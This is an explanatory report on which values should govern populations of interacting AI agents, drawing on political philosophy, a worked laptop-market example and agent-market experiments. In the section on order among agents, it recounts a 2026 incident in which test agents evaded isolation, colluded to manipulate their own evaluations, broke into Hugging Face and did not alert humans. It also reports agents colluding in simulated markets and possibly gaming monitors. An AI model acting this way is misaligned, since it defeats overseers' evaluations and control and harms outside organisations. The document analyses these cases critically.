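# Order, predictability and openness: which values should come first in governing societies of AI agents

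## AI agent societies and the values at issue

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step supervision, often on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Many of today's agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which such an agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. A chatbot asked for a cheap laptop will name a few, while an agent can search the listings, make an offer and try another seller if the first refuses.

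A buyer's AI agent may deal with a seller's agent. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected their agents to one another, but consumers' agents were starting to use companies' online services. Once agents with different principals trade, negotiate and work together, somebody has to decide what rules they follow and what purpose those rules serve. Order, predictability, freedom of entry and democratic participation are four possible purposes. They conflict, so somebody also has to decide which should come first and whether the ranking should change as a population of agents matures.

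### When agents with different principals meet

A software firm can run a planner agent, a coding agent and a reviewer agent without much thought about fairness between them, because they all serve one job and the firm can reconfigure them if they get in each other's way. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such a team with a population in which each agent pursues its own objective, or its user's, even when that hinders the others. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) traces the problem of designing for such populations to Rosenschein and Zlotkin, who called their 1994 treatment of automated negotiation *Rules of Encounter* because the designer's task is to set the rules. The designer cannot assume that the negotiators want the same outcome.

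Societies of AI agents can need rules even when each agent is competent and loyal, as research on pricing shows. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys experiments in which independent pricing agents, playing a repeated price-setting game, set prices above the competitive level. It also cites evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. One explanation in that literature is that the algorithms experiment too little, so they settle into a cautious strategy and stop trying the price cuts that would move them out of it. Forcing them to keep experimenting pushes prices back towards the competitive level. From its owner's point of view, each agent is working properly because it earns a good margin, but buyers pay more as a result.

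AI agents that buy on people's behalf can do collective damage through errors that hardly matter individually. An agent never knows its principal's tastes perfectly, so it will sometimes buy the wrong thing. Hadfield and Koh point out that in a large market these mistakes don't affect prices if they are independent of one another and average out to zero. But if thousands of agents share a slight bias towards the same marketplace, their mistakes don't average out, and prices can stop reflecting what people want. Agents are rather likely to share mistakes because operators run many copies from a single specification and, as Reid and colleagues note, one flaw then repeats across the whole population.

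Even agents with a common goal can fail as a group. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents (27 at her last count) share a chat, documents and usually a goal. In one session, the agents could ask humans to do physical tasks. One agent proposed a global artwork that a satellite could see, and another scaled the idea back to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the agents had added buried time capsules worldwide, environmental sensors, a schedule across 24 time zones and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made some sense, since a hunt needs locations and locations might need metadata, but the project grew too large and failed. This suggests that good intentions among all the agents would not be enough, although the Village is a field site, not a controlled experiment, and its agents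 mostly share goals, so it can't show what problems conflicting principals would add.

### When a population counts as a society

In November 2026, Lee and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, proposed four properties that a population of agents needs before it counts as a society. Each agent must have an objective that it can pursue independently. The population must have rules and governance. The agents must be autonomous, making their own decisions. And enough of them must interact for long enough to produce patterns that nobody could infer from the individual agents.

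The most important property of a society for this report is that it has rules. Lee and colleagues hold that agents across the internet that post, bargain and gather information for their users do not yet form a society, however often they interact, if they have no common protocol, shared norms or way to settle disputes.

If that is right, having no rules is not an option. Even someone who puts freedom of entry first has to say what newcomers are entering. The claim leaves open what the rules should protect, so it doesn't show that order should come first. A guarantee that anyone may join is a shared rule, and so is a voting procedure.

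One weakness of this claim is that Lee and colleagues define rules as constraints that the hosting system or platform imposes, which assumes there is a host. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) starts instead from social norms, which are unwritten and decentralised, and examines whether populations of language-model agents can develop and sustain them. Lee and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents reached shared conventions through decentralised interaction. An open network might therefore develop some rules of its own, so the claim may hold only for now.

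Their standard is also demanding, and they judge that no existing system meets it. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has enough agents, but its public posts don't show how much the agents decide for themselves and how much their users steer them. A looser definition works better for discussing values: an agent society is a lasting population of interacting AI agents, and the people they act for, under some shared rules. The definition includes the people because they are the ones who gain and lose money and who might want a vote.

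The scope for dispute about values depends on who runs the system. In a closed system, one operator runs every agent, as an insurer might in an internal claims pipeline, and can settle most conflicts by changing the agents. In an open system, agents with different principals come and go, and no operator controls them all. Reid and colleagues also distinguish the public internet, which has no central authority and where strangers distrust each other by default, from what they call federated governance, where several organisations bring their own agents under a common set of rules. An online marketplace is federated in this sense because outsiders own the agents, even though one company may own the venue and write its terms.

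### What the rules cover and who writes them

An institution is a set of rules, with ways of applying and enforcing them, that shapes how participants behave. An institution for agents needs to establish who may take part, what participants may do, who enforces the rules and who can change them. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) cites Boella and van der Torre's distinction between regulative norms, which constrain behaviour, and constitutive norms, which create facts. For example, "an accepted offer counts as a sale" is a constitutive norm. It prohibits nothing, but without a rule like it, two agents could negotiate indefinitely without ever making a trade.

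Whoever has the power to change an agent society's rules can change everything else about how it is governed. *Governance by Design* (2026), a proposed architecture for agent societies that span the internet, puts amendment procedures and limits on authority in an operating rulebook, separate from the ultimate values the rulebook must serve. Real institutions for agents are rarely organized this clearly. Platforms, protocol bodies, AI developers and governments currently all write parts of the rules.

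eBay sets the rules for AI agents on its platform and can change them. Its user agreement bars "buy-for-me agents" and similar bots that place orders without human review, as Apetrei (2026) reports in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*.

Protocol bodies maintain the technical standards that agents use to communicate. Agent2Agent, one such open standard, moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 member organisations by October. A communication standard that everyone uses is less neutral than it sounds, because it also determines what an agent must be able to do to take part.

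AI developers shape agents' conduct directly. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer within the limits developers set. The other party to a deal gives no instructions in this scheme, although reducing harm is one of the document's five values. The document is partly aspirational, and OpenAI concedes that current models don't fully live up to it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* placed the revision in the context of the scrutiny that followed the July 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI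 test.

Governments mostly apply laws that predate agents. In Britain, a forum of regulators told ministers on 16 November 2026 that firms should identify and meet the legal requirements before they launch a personal AI agent, and check again whenever the product changes. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that the competition authority confirmed on 24 November that Meta had amended the consumer terms for its agent, Muse, after talks with the authority. A British shopper who sends an agent to an online marketplace could be subject to all four kinds of rule-writer at once.

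### Four values in one market

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 900 buyers' agents haggle with 100 sellers' agents over used laptops on a site that one company owns. A seller's agent can describe a worn battery as new, which adds $60 to the price. Buyers prove the lie one time in five, and the seller currently faces no penalty when they do.

Markets roughly like this may arrive soon. Meta and the company Sierra are developing a Personal Agent Protocol with partners that include Walmart and Shopify. According to Qazinform's *Meta joins efforts to set new standard for AI agents*, consumers would decide what access to give their agents, and companies would limit what those agents can do.

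Order is a stable state in which most participants keep to shared rules because they gain nothing by breaking them. On the laptop site lying is profitable, so someone who puts order first will want a penalty large enough to change that. Each seller could be required to post a deposit, lose it whenever a buyer proves a lie, and post a new one to go on trading. If the deposit is D dollars, a lie brings in $60 and costs D/5 on average, so any deposit above $300, such as $320, makes lying unprofitable. Without a deposit, most sales might still be honest because most of the sellers are honest people, but that would not be order in this sense, and it might not last with the next hundred sellers. *Behavior is Not Enough* argues more generally that populations can behave alike out of imitation, shared expectations or strategy, and that these states differ in how stable they are.

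Predictability is how well participants can foresee how agents will act, how the people in charge will apply the rules, or what outcomes will follow. On the laptop site, someone who cares most about predictable rules would want a published list of faults and penalties, and a month's notice before any change. Some kinds of predictability can work against order. If the site also announces which listings it will inspect, a dishonest seller can lie in the others without being caught by an inspection.

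Freedom of entry is the ability of new agents, developers and users to take part without permission from those already there. Someone who puts it first would scrap or greatly reduce the deposit, since a student who sells two laptops a year at a profit of $50 each is unlikely to tie up $320 to do it. Registration, which requires an agent to be recorded and linked to a responsible party before it may act, is also a barrier to entry, though usually a lower one.

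Democratic participation means that the people who are subject to the rules or affected by them have a real say in making and changing them. Its supporters would let the buyers and sellers, and perhaps the repair shops that depend on the trade, vote on the deposit. The value concerns who decides, so it does not favour any particular amount. Democratic participation and freedom of entry together make up openness, but one can exist without the other. If only the sellers had a vote, the 100 already on the site might choose a deposit of $1,000 to keep newcomers out. The company could also let everyone join without consulting anyone about the rules.

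### What it means to put a value first

A priority is a ranking of values, and "order first" can mean at least three things. The laptop site helps to separate them. Suppose the company has narrowed its choice to two deposits, with these invented results:

| Deposit | Sellers who stay | Dishonest sales |
|---|---|---|
| $320 | 60 | 2% |
| $100 | 100 | 6% |

Under an absolute priority, one value has to be met before another counts. Suppose the company gives order absolute priority over freedom of entry, and treats order as met when fewer than 3% of sales are dishonest. It would then choose the $320 deposit, which shuts out forty sellers, and would still choose it if it shut out ten thousand. Freedom of entry could only decide between rules that both meet the threshold. How severe this is depends a lot on where the company sets that threshold. At 7%, both deposits meet it, so freedom of entry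 decides and the company chooses the $100 deposit, even though order still has absolute priority.

A weighted priority lets the values trade off at some rate. Raising the deposit from $100 to $320 cuts the share of dishonest sales by four percentage points but loses forty sellers, so the break-even rate is ten sellers per point. A company willing to lose twelve sellers per point picks $320, and one willing to lose only eight picks $100. Both could truthfully say they care more about order than entry. The rate is hard to set because a buyer with a dead battery and a student with a laptop to sell will name very different ones.

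A priority can also hold for a limited period. The company might require a $320 deposit for the first year and $100 after that, or keep the higher deposit until dishonest sales have stayed below 3% for six months. The first approach lowers the deposit even if the market isn't ready, and the second might never lower it.

The Agent Name Service, which links each agent to an internet domain that its operator controls, put a steering committee in place first and set a deadline for elections. According to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, the project began under the Linux Foundation in November 2026 with five committee members, three of them from GoDaddy. The charter requires a first election within 12 months, and after that no company may hold half or more of the seats.

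Any such arrangement risks lock-in, where an early choice is hard to reverse even when a better one is known. On the laptop site, a deposit requirement that the company meant to keep for a year could easily last longer. By then, the only sellers left to consult would be the sixty who had paid the deposit.

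## Order: why it is put first, and order for whom

A company that asks for a $320 deposit and loses forty sellers as a result needs a reason to rank order above freedom of entry. The best-known reason comes from *Leviathan* (1651), by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes argues that people can't have liberty or prosperity without order, so whoever wants them has to want order first, though he doesn't argue that order is worth more than they are.

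### Hobbes's argument, and what Williams kept of it

Hobbes imagines people living with no common power over them. He takes them to be roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with a few friends. They want some of the same things and can't all have them. Since nobody can be sure what a neighbour intends, even a person who would be content with a small farm has reason to strike first. Hobbes calls this condition war, by which he means a standing readiness to fight, even during long stretches without fighting.

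People have little reason to plant a field if someone else may take the harvest, and trade, building and learning fail for the same reason. Promises don't help much, because whoever keeps their side first can't be sure the other will follow. Hobbes therefore thinks agreements are only words unless some power punishes the people who break them. His most disputed conclusion is that this power must be a sovereign with undivided authority, which subjects have almost no right to contest.

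The British philosopher Bernard Williams kept Hobbes's argument for order but not his conclusion about the sovereign. In "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory", an essay in Goodin and Pettit's anthology *Contemporary Political Philosophy* (2019), he says the "first" political question is how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. It comes first because people have to answer it before they can answer, or even pose, any other political question.

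Williams adds that a society has to keep answering the question as circumstances change, so order isn't a stage it completes before moving on to freedom. (Samuel Huntington and others did argue for such stages, but theirs is a historical claim that needs historical evidence.) Williams also thinks that keeping order is necessary but not sufficient for a state to be legitimate. He reads Hobbes as believing that order was so hard to secure that its demands settled nearly every other political arrangement. But if several arrangements would keep order, people still have to choose between them on other grounds.

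### Do the premises hold for agents?

Hobbes relies heavily on fear. He counts the fear of death among the passions that incline people to peace, along with the desire for a comfortable life. An AI agent may have no such fear, and because its operator can start another copy, deleting it may be little loss to anyone. There is some evidence that agents will treat themselves as expendable. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), an essay on the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, describes agents that risked crashing or ending their own runs to get information that would help the others, so the threat of shutdown would probably not have stopped them.

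Order among agents therefore needs another kind of penalty. The deposit on the laptop site works even if the seller's agent fears nothing, because the seller loses $320 and the agent is supposed to look after the seller's money. So Hobbes's argument can hold for agents that don't fear death, but only if each agent acts for someone who has something to lose and whom the rules can penalize.

Rough equality is harder to replace, because a firm with enough money can run a thousand copies of its agent, and the owner of a marketplace can cut off any agent it likes. This inequality makes order easier to establish, since a dominant firm can impose it. But it also removes one of Hobbes's reasons for expecting fair terms, that no party is strong enough to hold out for better terms for itself.

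Helpful agents can come into conflict even though they aren't selfish. Lechner, in *On Silviya Lechner*, a reply to critics of her book on Hobbes, points out that people can seek power for altruistic motives as well as selfish ones. Similarly, two devoted agents are in conflict if each wants the last cheap laptop for its own user.

I doubt that anyone can apply the claim about other goods to agents without cutting it down a good deal.

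Hobbes meant more than survival by "safety", but the danger he had in mind was collapse. Few decisions about agents are choices between order and collapse. People on the laptop site could trade, and could have held a vote, whether 2% or 6% of sales were dishonest. Courts and police also enforce the law there, whatever deposit the site charges.

The argument therefore supports an absolute priority for some minimum of order, below which trade and voting break down. It is no reason to prefer 2% to 6%. Someone who wants the higher deposit has to argue that the extra honesty is worth losing forty sellers. That is a case for a weighted priority, and it needs evidence about both the benefit of the extra honesty and the harm of losing the sellers.

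### When the participants do the punishing

Hobbes's order depends on a sovereign, which is a practical problem on the open internet, where no authority can punish every agent. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models order without such an authority. Their *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) criticizes theories of law for tending to assume either that a government already exists to impose penalties or that people have a taste for fairness and obedience. Assuming a government leaves unexplained how people build order without one.

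Hadfield and Weingast imagine two buyers who trade repeatedly with one seller and pay in advance. Occasionally the seller can deliver something worse than it promised and keep the savings. The buyers can't sue, but each can refuse to buy for a period. Let P be the price, c the saving from cheating, and δ the value today of a dollar next period. A boycott by one buyer costs the seller δ(P − c), and a boycott by both costs it 2δ(P − c). The model covers cases where c lies between these two amounts, so cheating is profitable if only one buyer boycotts but not if both do.

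The buyers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. Each has a private view of what the seller owes her, which the other can't fully predict, so they need a shared classification of wrongs. A third party, such as a court, a merchants' guild or a group of village elders, can supply one. The third party says which deliveries are wrongful but has no power to punish anyone, and the buyers decide whether to act on what it says. Hadfield and Weingast argue that buyers will do so only if the classification has certain qualities, including clarity and stability.

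In the model, a buyer stops buying from a seller who wronged someone else to show that she still finds the shared rules worth supporting. If she keeps buying, the other buyer infers that she has given up on the rules and stops boycotting too, and the seller can cheat them both again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating gains the seller 3. The seller loses 2 if one buyer leaves and 5 if both do, because it then has no sales to cover its rent. A lone boycott leaves the seller 1 ahead, while a joint boycott leaves it 2 behind, so only a joint boycott deters cheating. Each buyer loses 1 by boycotting. If the boycott keeps order going, each buyer gains 0.5 in every later period, and with δ at 0.8 that gain is worth 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 0.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 2. A buyer who expects the other to join is therefore better off boycotting, because it gives up 1 to keep something worth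 2.

With a δ of 0.6, continued order is worth only 0.75 and she would do better to keep buying. She also needs to think the other buyer is more likely than not to boycott, because she loses the 1 whatever happens but gets the 2 only if both boycott. If the two of them often disagree about whether "light wear" covers a dying battery, she can't be that confident. A clear classification can therefore deter cheating even though whoever issues it never punishes anybody.

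AI agents might not behave like these buyers. An agent told to find the cheapest laptop today has no reason to pass up a bargain for the sake of next year's market. Its principal may have a reason, but somebody has to include it in the agent's instructions and specify whose classification to follow.

Hadfield and Weingast also show how such an order can leave people out. Suppose there is a third buyer, but a boycott by the first two is still enough to deter the seller. The shared rules then don't have to protect the third. In their example, the first two belong to an elite and the third is a peasant, and the rules can treat a bad delivery as wrongful only when it harms the elite. If the seller might have to rely on any two of the three next time, the peasant's boycott matters too, and the rules have to cover the peasant. In this model, people get protection because others need their help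 with punishment. Someone who buys one laptop every five years, or who has no agent, can offer little of that help.

### Order that nobody imposed

The economist Friedrich Hayek held that order can arise without anyone designing it, as people adjust to one another. His examples included languages, customs and markets. Hadfield and Weingast depart somewhat from this view, because in their model an identifiable institution deliberately decides what counts as wrong. They expect norms to arise spontaneously more easily where everyone already agrees on what cheating is. As participants become more varied, they disagree more often and need someone to settle what the rules mean.

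The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected evidence that communities can govern themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied villages and associations that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a farmer could send only as many cows to the common alpine meadow as he could feed over the winter. This rule was easy to check, and it tied each family's use of the meadow to its supply of winter feed, which the family couldn't quickly increase.

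Ostrom drew eight design principles from the arrangements that lasted. These arrangements had clear boundaries, so people knew who could use the resource. Their rules suited local conditions, and most of the people they governed could help change them. Monitors answered to the users. Penalties began small and grew with repeated offences, and people had cheap ways to settle disputes. Governments respected the community's right to organise, and large systems were governed in layers, starting with smaller groups.

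These cases count against Hobbes's claim that only an undivided sovereign can keep order, although most of the communities had a state in the background. A defender of Hobbes can reply that these communities had advantages which agent societies lack. The families of Törbel knew one another and expected to meet again every summer. Clear boundaries are the first of Ostrom's principles, so her evidence is about groups with fairly stable membership. It doesn't show that a group open to anyone could keep order without such a sovereign.

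Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, explains that agents make this difficult because operators can copy them, replace them or run them under changing identities, which weakens reputations and makes penalties harder to enforce. If the cheating seller in the example can return next week under a new name, it no longer loses 5 from a joint boycott, and the buyers' patience makes no difference. Hobbes's own argument for keeping promises has the same weakness, because it works only if the group can recognise someone who breaks them. He imagines a "fool" who asks why he shouldn't break a promise when doing so would benefit him, and answers that no group would knowingly accept such a person.

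Reputations also have to spread, and people often spread them through gossip. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compared Moltbook, a social network for agents, with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board for people, and found less gossip on Moltbook. This is only weak evidence that agents will struggle to keep track of cheats, because the two forums differ in other ways and agents could pass on reputations through ratings or transaction records.

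Törnberg would hold the people or organisations that operate the agents accountable, using records of what each agent did. This could restore the repeated dealings that both Ostrom's villages and the boycott depend on, because the operator remains when the agent is gone. An agent society might then keep order without a sovereign, though it would still need some control over who enters.

### Written principles and enforced rules

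Hobbes's claim that promises need a power behind them is easier to test on agents than on people, because researchers can rerun the same market with different rules. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues did this in *Institutional AI* (2026), using a simulated market with two firms and two products. Each round, each firm's agent decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Earlier work had found that language-model agents in such a market tend to divide it, each taking over one product, even though they can't talk to each other and haven't been told to collude.

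The team tested three language models in six pairings, three with the same model on both sides and three mixed. They ran 90 simulations under each of three regimes. In one, the agents tried to maximise profit without any governance. In another, each agent's instructions included a written ban on collusion and market division, but there was no penalty for ignoring it.

The third regime had public rules and a program to enforce them. The program monitored output and market shares for signs of collusion and responded with a warning, then fines, then suspension from the market. The fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and 100%, with a minimum of $200. Firms could earn back their good standing. Before each round, the agents read a notice about their status, but the program never changed their decisions. Like the laptop deposit, the penalties are meant to make cheating unprofitable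 on average.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0, for no evidence of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion.

| Regime | Mean score | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written principles only | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforced public rules | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made very little difference. When GPT-5 Mini played both firms, the mean score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with the ban in place. Enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairings. That consistency is more important evidence than the number of runs (90), because runs of the same pairing share models and instructions, so they aren't fully independent.

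Enforcement clearly worked better than a written ban here, but the experiment probably overstates its advantage. The score relies on concentration and specialisation, which were also among the signals the program watched. Agents could have learned to keep those figures down while holding back competition in some other way. The researchers acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds. They also note that two firms with no entry or exit make a narrow test, so the result doesn't show how enforcement would work with newcomers or with sellers who return under another name.

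The agents also kept breaking the rules. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, suspended firms 12 times, and had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. No run under any regime scored 0. This is well short of a stable order, and looks more like one where violations are falling but still need frequent enforcement.

The market without governance had a certain stability. When two firms each keep to one product, both benefit and buyers lose. The experiment represented buyers with a formula that turned output into prices, rather than with agents, so they could not boycott anyone.

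### Order among agents and order for people

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents organised itself in a way that harmed outsiders. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents through cybersecurity tests and meant them to work in isolation. As Törnberg recounts, they found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, shared discoveries and divided up the work. They worked together to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face to get information about the evaluation system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the research organisation's staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, describes a hack that lasted several days.

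The agents developed something like rules. According to *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), they had conventions for identifying themselves and replying to one another, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared resources. The conventions spread by imitation, and agents sometimes invented the same one independently. *The Hermon Moment* finds both hierarchy and cooperation between equals, since some agents became coordinators and one passed its accumulated work to a successor.

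Some agents seem to have put the group ahead of their own tasks. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one agent wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning. The agent tried to delay, but the others apparently persuaded it to run an experiment that would make its own attempt fail. David Rein, a METR employee who didn't work on the investigation, said OpenAI had a "complex mini-society of AIs" in its infrastructure.

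It is uncertain whether this was order in the full sense. *The Crowd in the Machine* leaves open how widely the agents followed their conventions and what happened to those that didn't. If there was no penalty, the agents may have been copying one another, which is a less stable basis for rules. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hack, to read the records. Mother Jones quotes them as admitting they weren't confident they would have noticed it lying.

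Researchers also disagree about where such conventions come from. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), which reconstructs a similar episode on a public wiki, partly answers Barrie and Törnberg's objection that seemingly emergent behaviour may be left over from training data. One marker that the wiki agents used came from a task written in May 2026, so they can't have learned that marker in training, but they may well have learned the habit of making markers. Where the conventions come from affects who can fix the problem. Developers might be able to train a habit away, whereas conventions that arise from the situation call for changes to the situation.

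The agents would have rated highly if judged only on how well they coordinated, but none of this cooperation helped the people concerned. OpenAI lost control of its tests, and Hugging Face suffered a break-in. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unofficial explainer, found three agents that considered warning a human, and reports that METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

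Törnberg distinguishes what a population of agents can accomplish together from whether its activities stay directed towards human purposes. The July agents accomplished a lot together, but their activities strayed from human purposes. Better coordination made this worse, because isolated agents would probably have achieved less. Putting order first could therefore do harm if it means rewarding smooth cooperation among agents regardless of its purpose.

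Williams asks whom an order serves. Hobbes wanted the state to save people from terror, and Williams insists that the state must not then rule by terror itself. Under what he calls the Basic Legitimation Demand, a legitimate state has to offer a justification to everyone over whom it claims authority, and having power doesn't count as one. His example of failure is ancient Sparta, where citizens openly treated the Helots, the people they had enslaved, as enemies. In at least one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the Helots when they took office. The Helots had no reason not to revolt, however orderly life was for the citizens.

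Williams was writing about states, and his demand applies less strictly to a marketplace that people can easily leave. It becomes more pressing as leaving gets harder, for example if most laptop sales move to one site. The company would then owe the student who can't afford the deposit a better justification than its ownership of the site. Even if all the buyers' agents accepted the company's terms, that would do little to justify them. Williams holds that acceptance doesn't justify power if the power itself produced the acceptance, and an operator can simply instruct its agents to accept. Finding out whether the order is acceptable requires asking the people those agents act for, and the people who have no agent.

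## Predictability: of agents, of rules and of outcomes

The $320 deposit on the laptop site deters a dishonest seller only if the seller expects to lose it after a proven lie. Keeping order through penalties therefore requires some predictability. But agents, rules and outcomes can each be predictable when the other two aren't, so a promise to put predictability first is too vague to be much use unless it specifies which kind.

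### How the three come apart

A simple program can be easy to predict even in a market where little else is. Suppose a seller's program describes every battery with at least 70% of its original capacity as showing "light wear". Anyone who knows this can predict its listings. But if two inspectors disagree about whether 72% counts as light wear, and nobody knows which one will handle a complaint, the seller can't predict whether it will keep its deposit. It is also hard to predict how many sellers will stay in the market.

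Agents built on language models are harder to predict than that program. Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability from its reliability, meaning how consistently it succeeds when it repeats a task. They note that language models are sensitive to small changes in how an instruction is worded.

Rules can be predictable even when agents aren't. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this in a simulated mining settlement. Whenever an agent tried to act, such as by hauling ore, a central ledger checked the attempt against the state of the world and either accepted it or refused it with a reason. The researchers then disabled parts of the agents' decision-making, shut agents down mid-task, replaced them with a language model and fed them false information.

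Replacing the original agents with language models greatly changed how the agents behaved and how much work they did. In quiet runs, the ledger accepted 16 to 18 acts from the original agents and 321 to 429 from the language models. A false report of a load of ore led the agents that believed it to make roughly 900 useless attempts per run. But the ledger refused all 5,455 of these attempts, and it never accepted the same work twice.

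These results come from one simulated world, with only three runs in most conditions, and no agent tried to get around the ledger. The language model claimed to have finished a job 2,581 times and was right every time, so the check on false claims never had to reject one. The ledger's checks were also easy, because a database records whether a load has reached its destination, whereas "light wear" is a matter of judgement.

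Outcomes can be predictable even when individual agents are not. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had computer programs make random bids and offers, restricted only so that they never traded at a loss. Nobody could predict a given program's next bid, but the market captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. The total number of penalties can also be predictable when rules are enforced inconsistently. If the two inspectors each take half of 1,000 borderline complaints, and only one of them would punish, the site can expect about 500 penalties without knowing who will be penalized.

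Predictable agents trading under predictable rules can still produce a crash that none of their owners foresaw. Suppose ten agents each hold one block of a share priced at $100, and each sale of a block lowers the price by $1. One agent sells when the price reaches $99, another at $98, and so on down to $90. An outsider sells a block, and the price drops to $99. The agent with the $99 trigger then sells, which triggers the next agent, and so on until all ten have sold and the price is $89. If the agent with the $95 trigger had used $94 instead, the selling would have stopped at $95.

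Each owner in this example could describe their agent's rule in a sentence. An analyst who knew all ten rules and the holdings could also have predicted the crash, but no single owner has all the rules. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that interactions between agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

Something like this happened on 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a widely marketed strategy of selling stock-index futures as prices fell. The presidential commission under Nicholas Brady blamed this selling for much of the crash, though economists still argue about how much it contributed. The software company Salesforce describes a milder case from its own research on agents. It is well known that language models are trained to be accommodating,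 but two of them in conversation can end up agreeing with each other endlessly.

A foreseeable outcome may be a bad one. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), each simulated trader makes a good that it can't use, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 from every unit it gets of two other goods. An honest one-for-one swap leaves both sides 2 better off. But a trader that takes its partner's unit and gives nothing in return gains 3, while the partner loses 1. The agents are also told that they have no obligation to cooperate. Under these conditions, it is easy to foresee that trade may dry up.

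Someone writing rules for an open market has more influence over how predictable the rules are than over how predictable the agents or outcomes are. A workshop paper by Donnat argues that governance there can't rely only on constraining the agents' design and must also work through institutions. Outcomes depend on what everyone does at once, as the falling share price illustrates, and a rule-writer can only nudge them.

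### What makes a rule foreseeable

According to Lee and colleagues, the rules of an agent society determine which actions agents may take, what information they can see, how conflicts are resolved and what happens after a violation. A company can publish most of this on one page, but it is much harder to publish how an inspector will resolve a particular conflict.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out what it takes in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, each of which breaks a different requirement. The laptop site could fail in the same eight ways:

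| Fuller's requirement | How the laptop site could fail it |
|---|---|
| There are general rules | Staff decide each complaint with no stated standard |
| The rules are public | The company keeps its list of faults secret |
| They apply to future conduct | A seller loses a deposit over a listing that broke no rule when it went up |
| They are clear | "Light wear" has no definition |
| They don't contradict one another | One rule demands a photograph of the battery and another bans it |
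| People can obey them | Sellers must guarantee how long a used battery will last |
| They stay fairly constant | The list of faults changes every day |
| Officials apply them as written | Inspectors overlook the lies of large sellers |

Fuller thought that a total failure on any one of these requirements leaves no legal system, but that a system can otherwise meet them to varying degrees. His reason is moral. Asking people to follow rules treats them as able to understand the rules and plan around them, and in return officials owe them rules they can follow. Even if an AI agent has no plans of its own for anyone to respect, its principal does.

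Another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, objected that these requirements make rules effective without making them just. The laptop site could announce, clearly and a year ahead, that only people with $10,000 in the bank may sell. That rule could satisfy all eight requirements, so putting predictable rules first would not prevent it.

Hadfield and Weingast reach an overlapping list without Fuller's moral premise, by asking what buyers need from a rule to boycott a cheat together. An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute reports the "legal attributes" they derive, including stability, generality, clarity, neutrality and impersonal reasoning. Clarity lets two buyers who have never met reach the same verdict on a delivery. Stability lets a buyer tell in March which wrongs others will punish in June. Generality helps her work out how the rule will treat a new kind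 of dispute. If the rule is neutral, a buyer who joins boycotts on behalf of others can expect it to protect her too.

When one company does all the enforcing, Fuller's argument for clear rules still applies, but Hadfield and Weingast's mostly doesn't. The laptop site holds the deposits and can keep one without anybody's help, so it doesn't need buyers to agree on what "light wear" means. Sellers still have to follow the rule, which is Fuller's reason for wanting it to be clear.

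Clear rules also keep honest people in the market. Suppose an honest seller makes $50 a sale and puts down a $320 deposit, and inspectors wrongly punish one honest listing in ten because "light wear" is vague. The seller then loses an average of $32 a sale. Vague rules can keep people out just as a larger deposit does, so making the rules more predictable here also makes it easier to enter the market.

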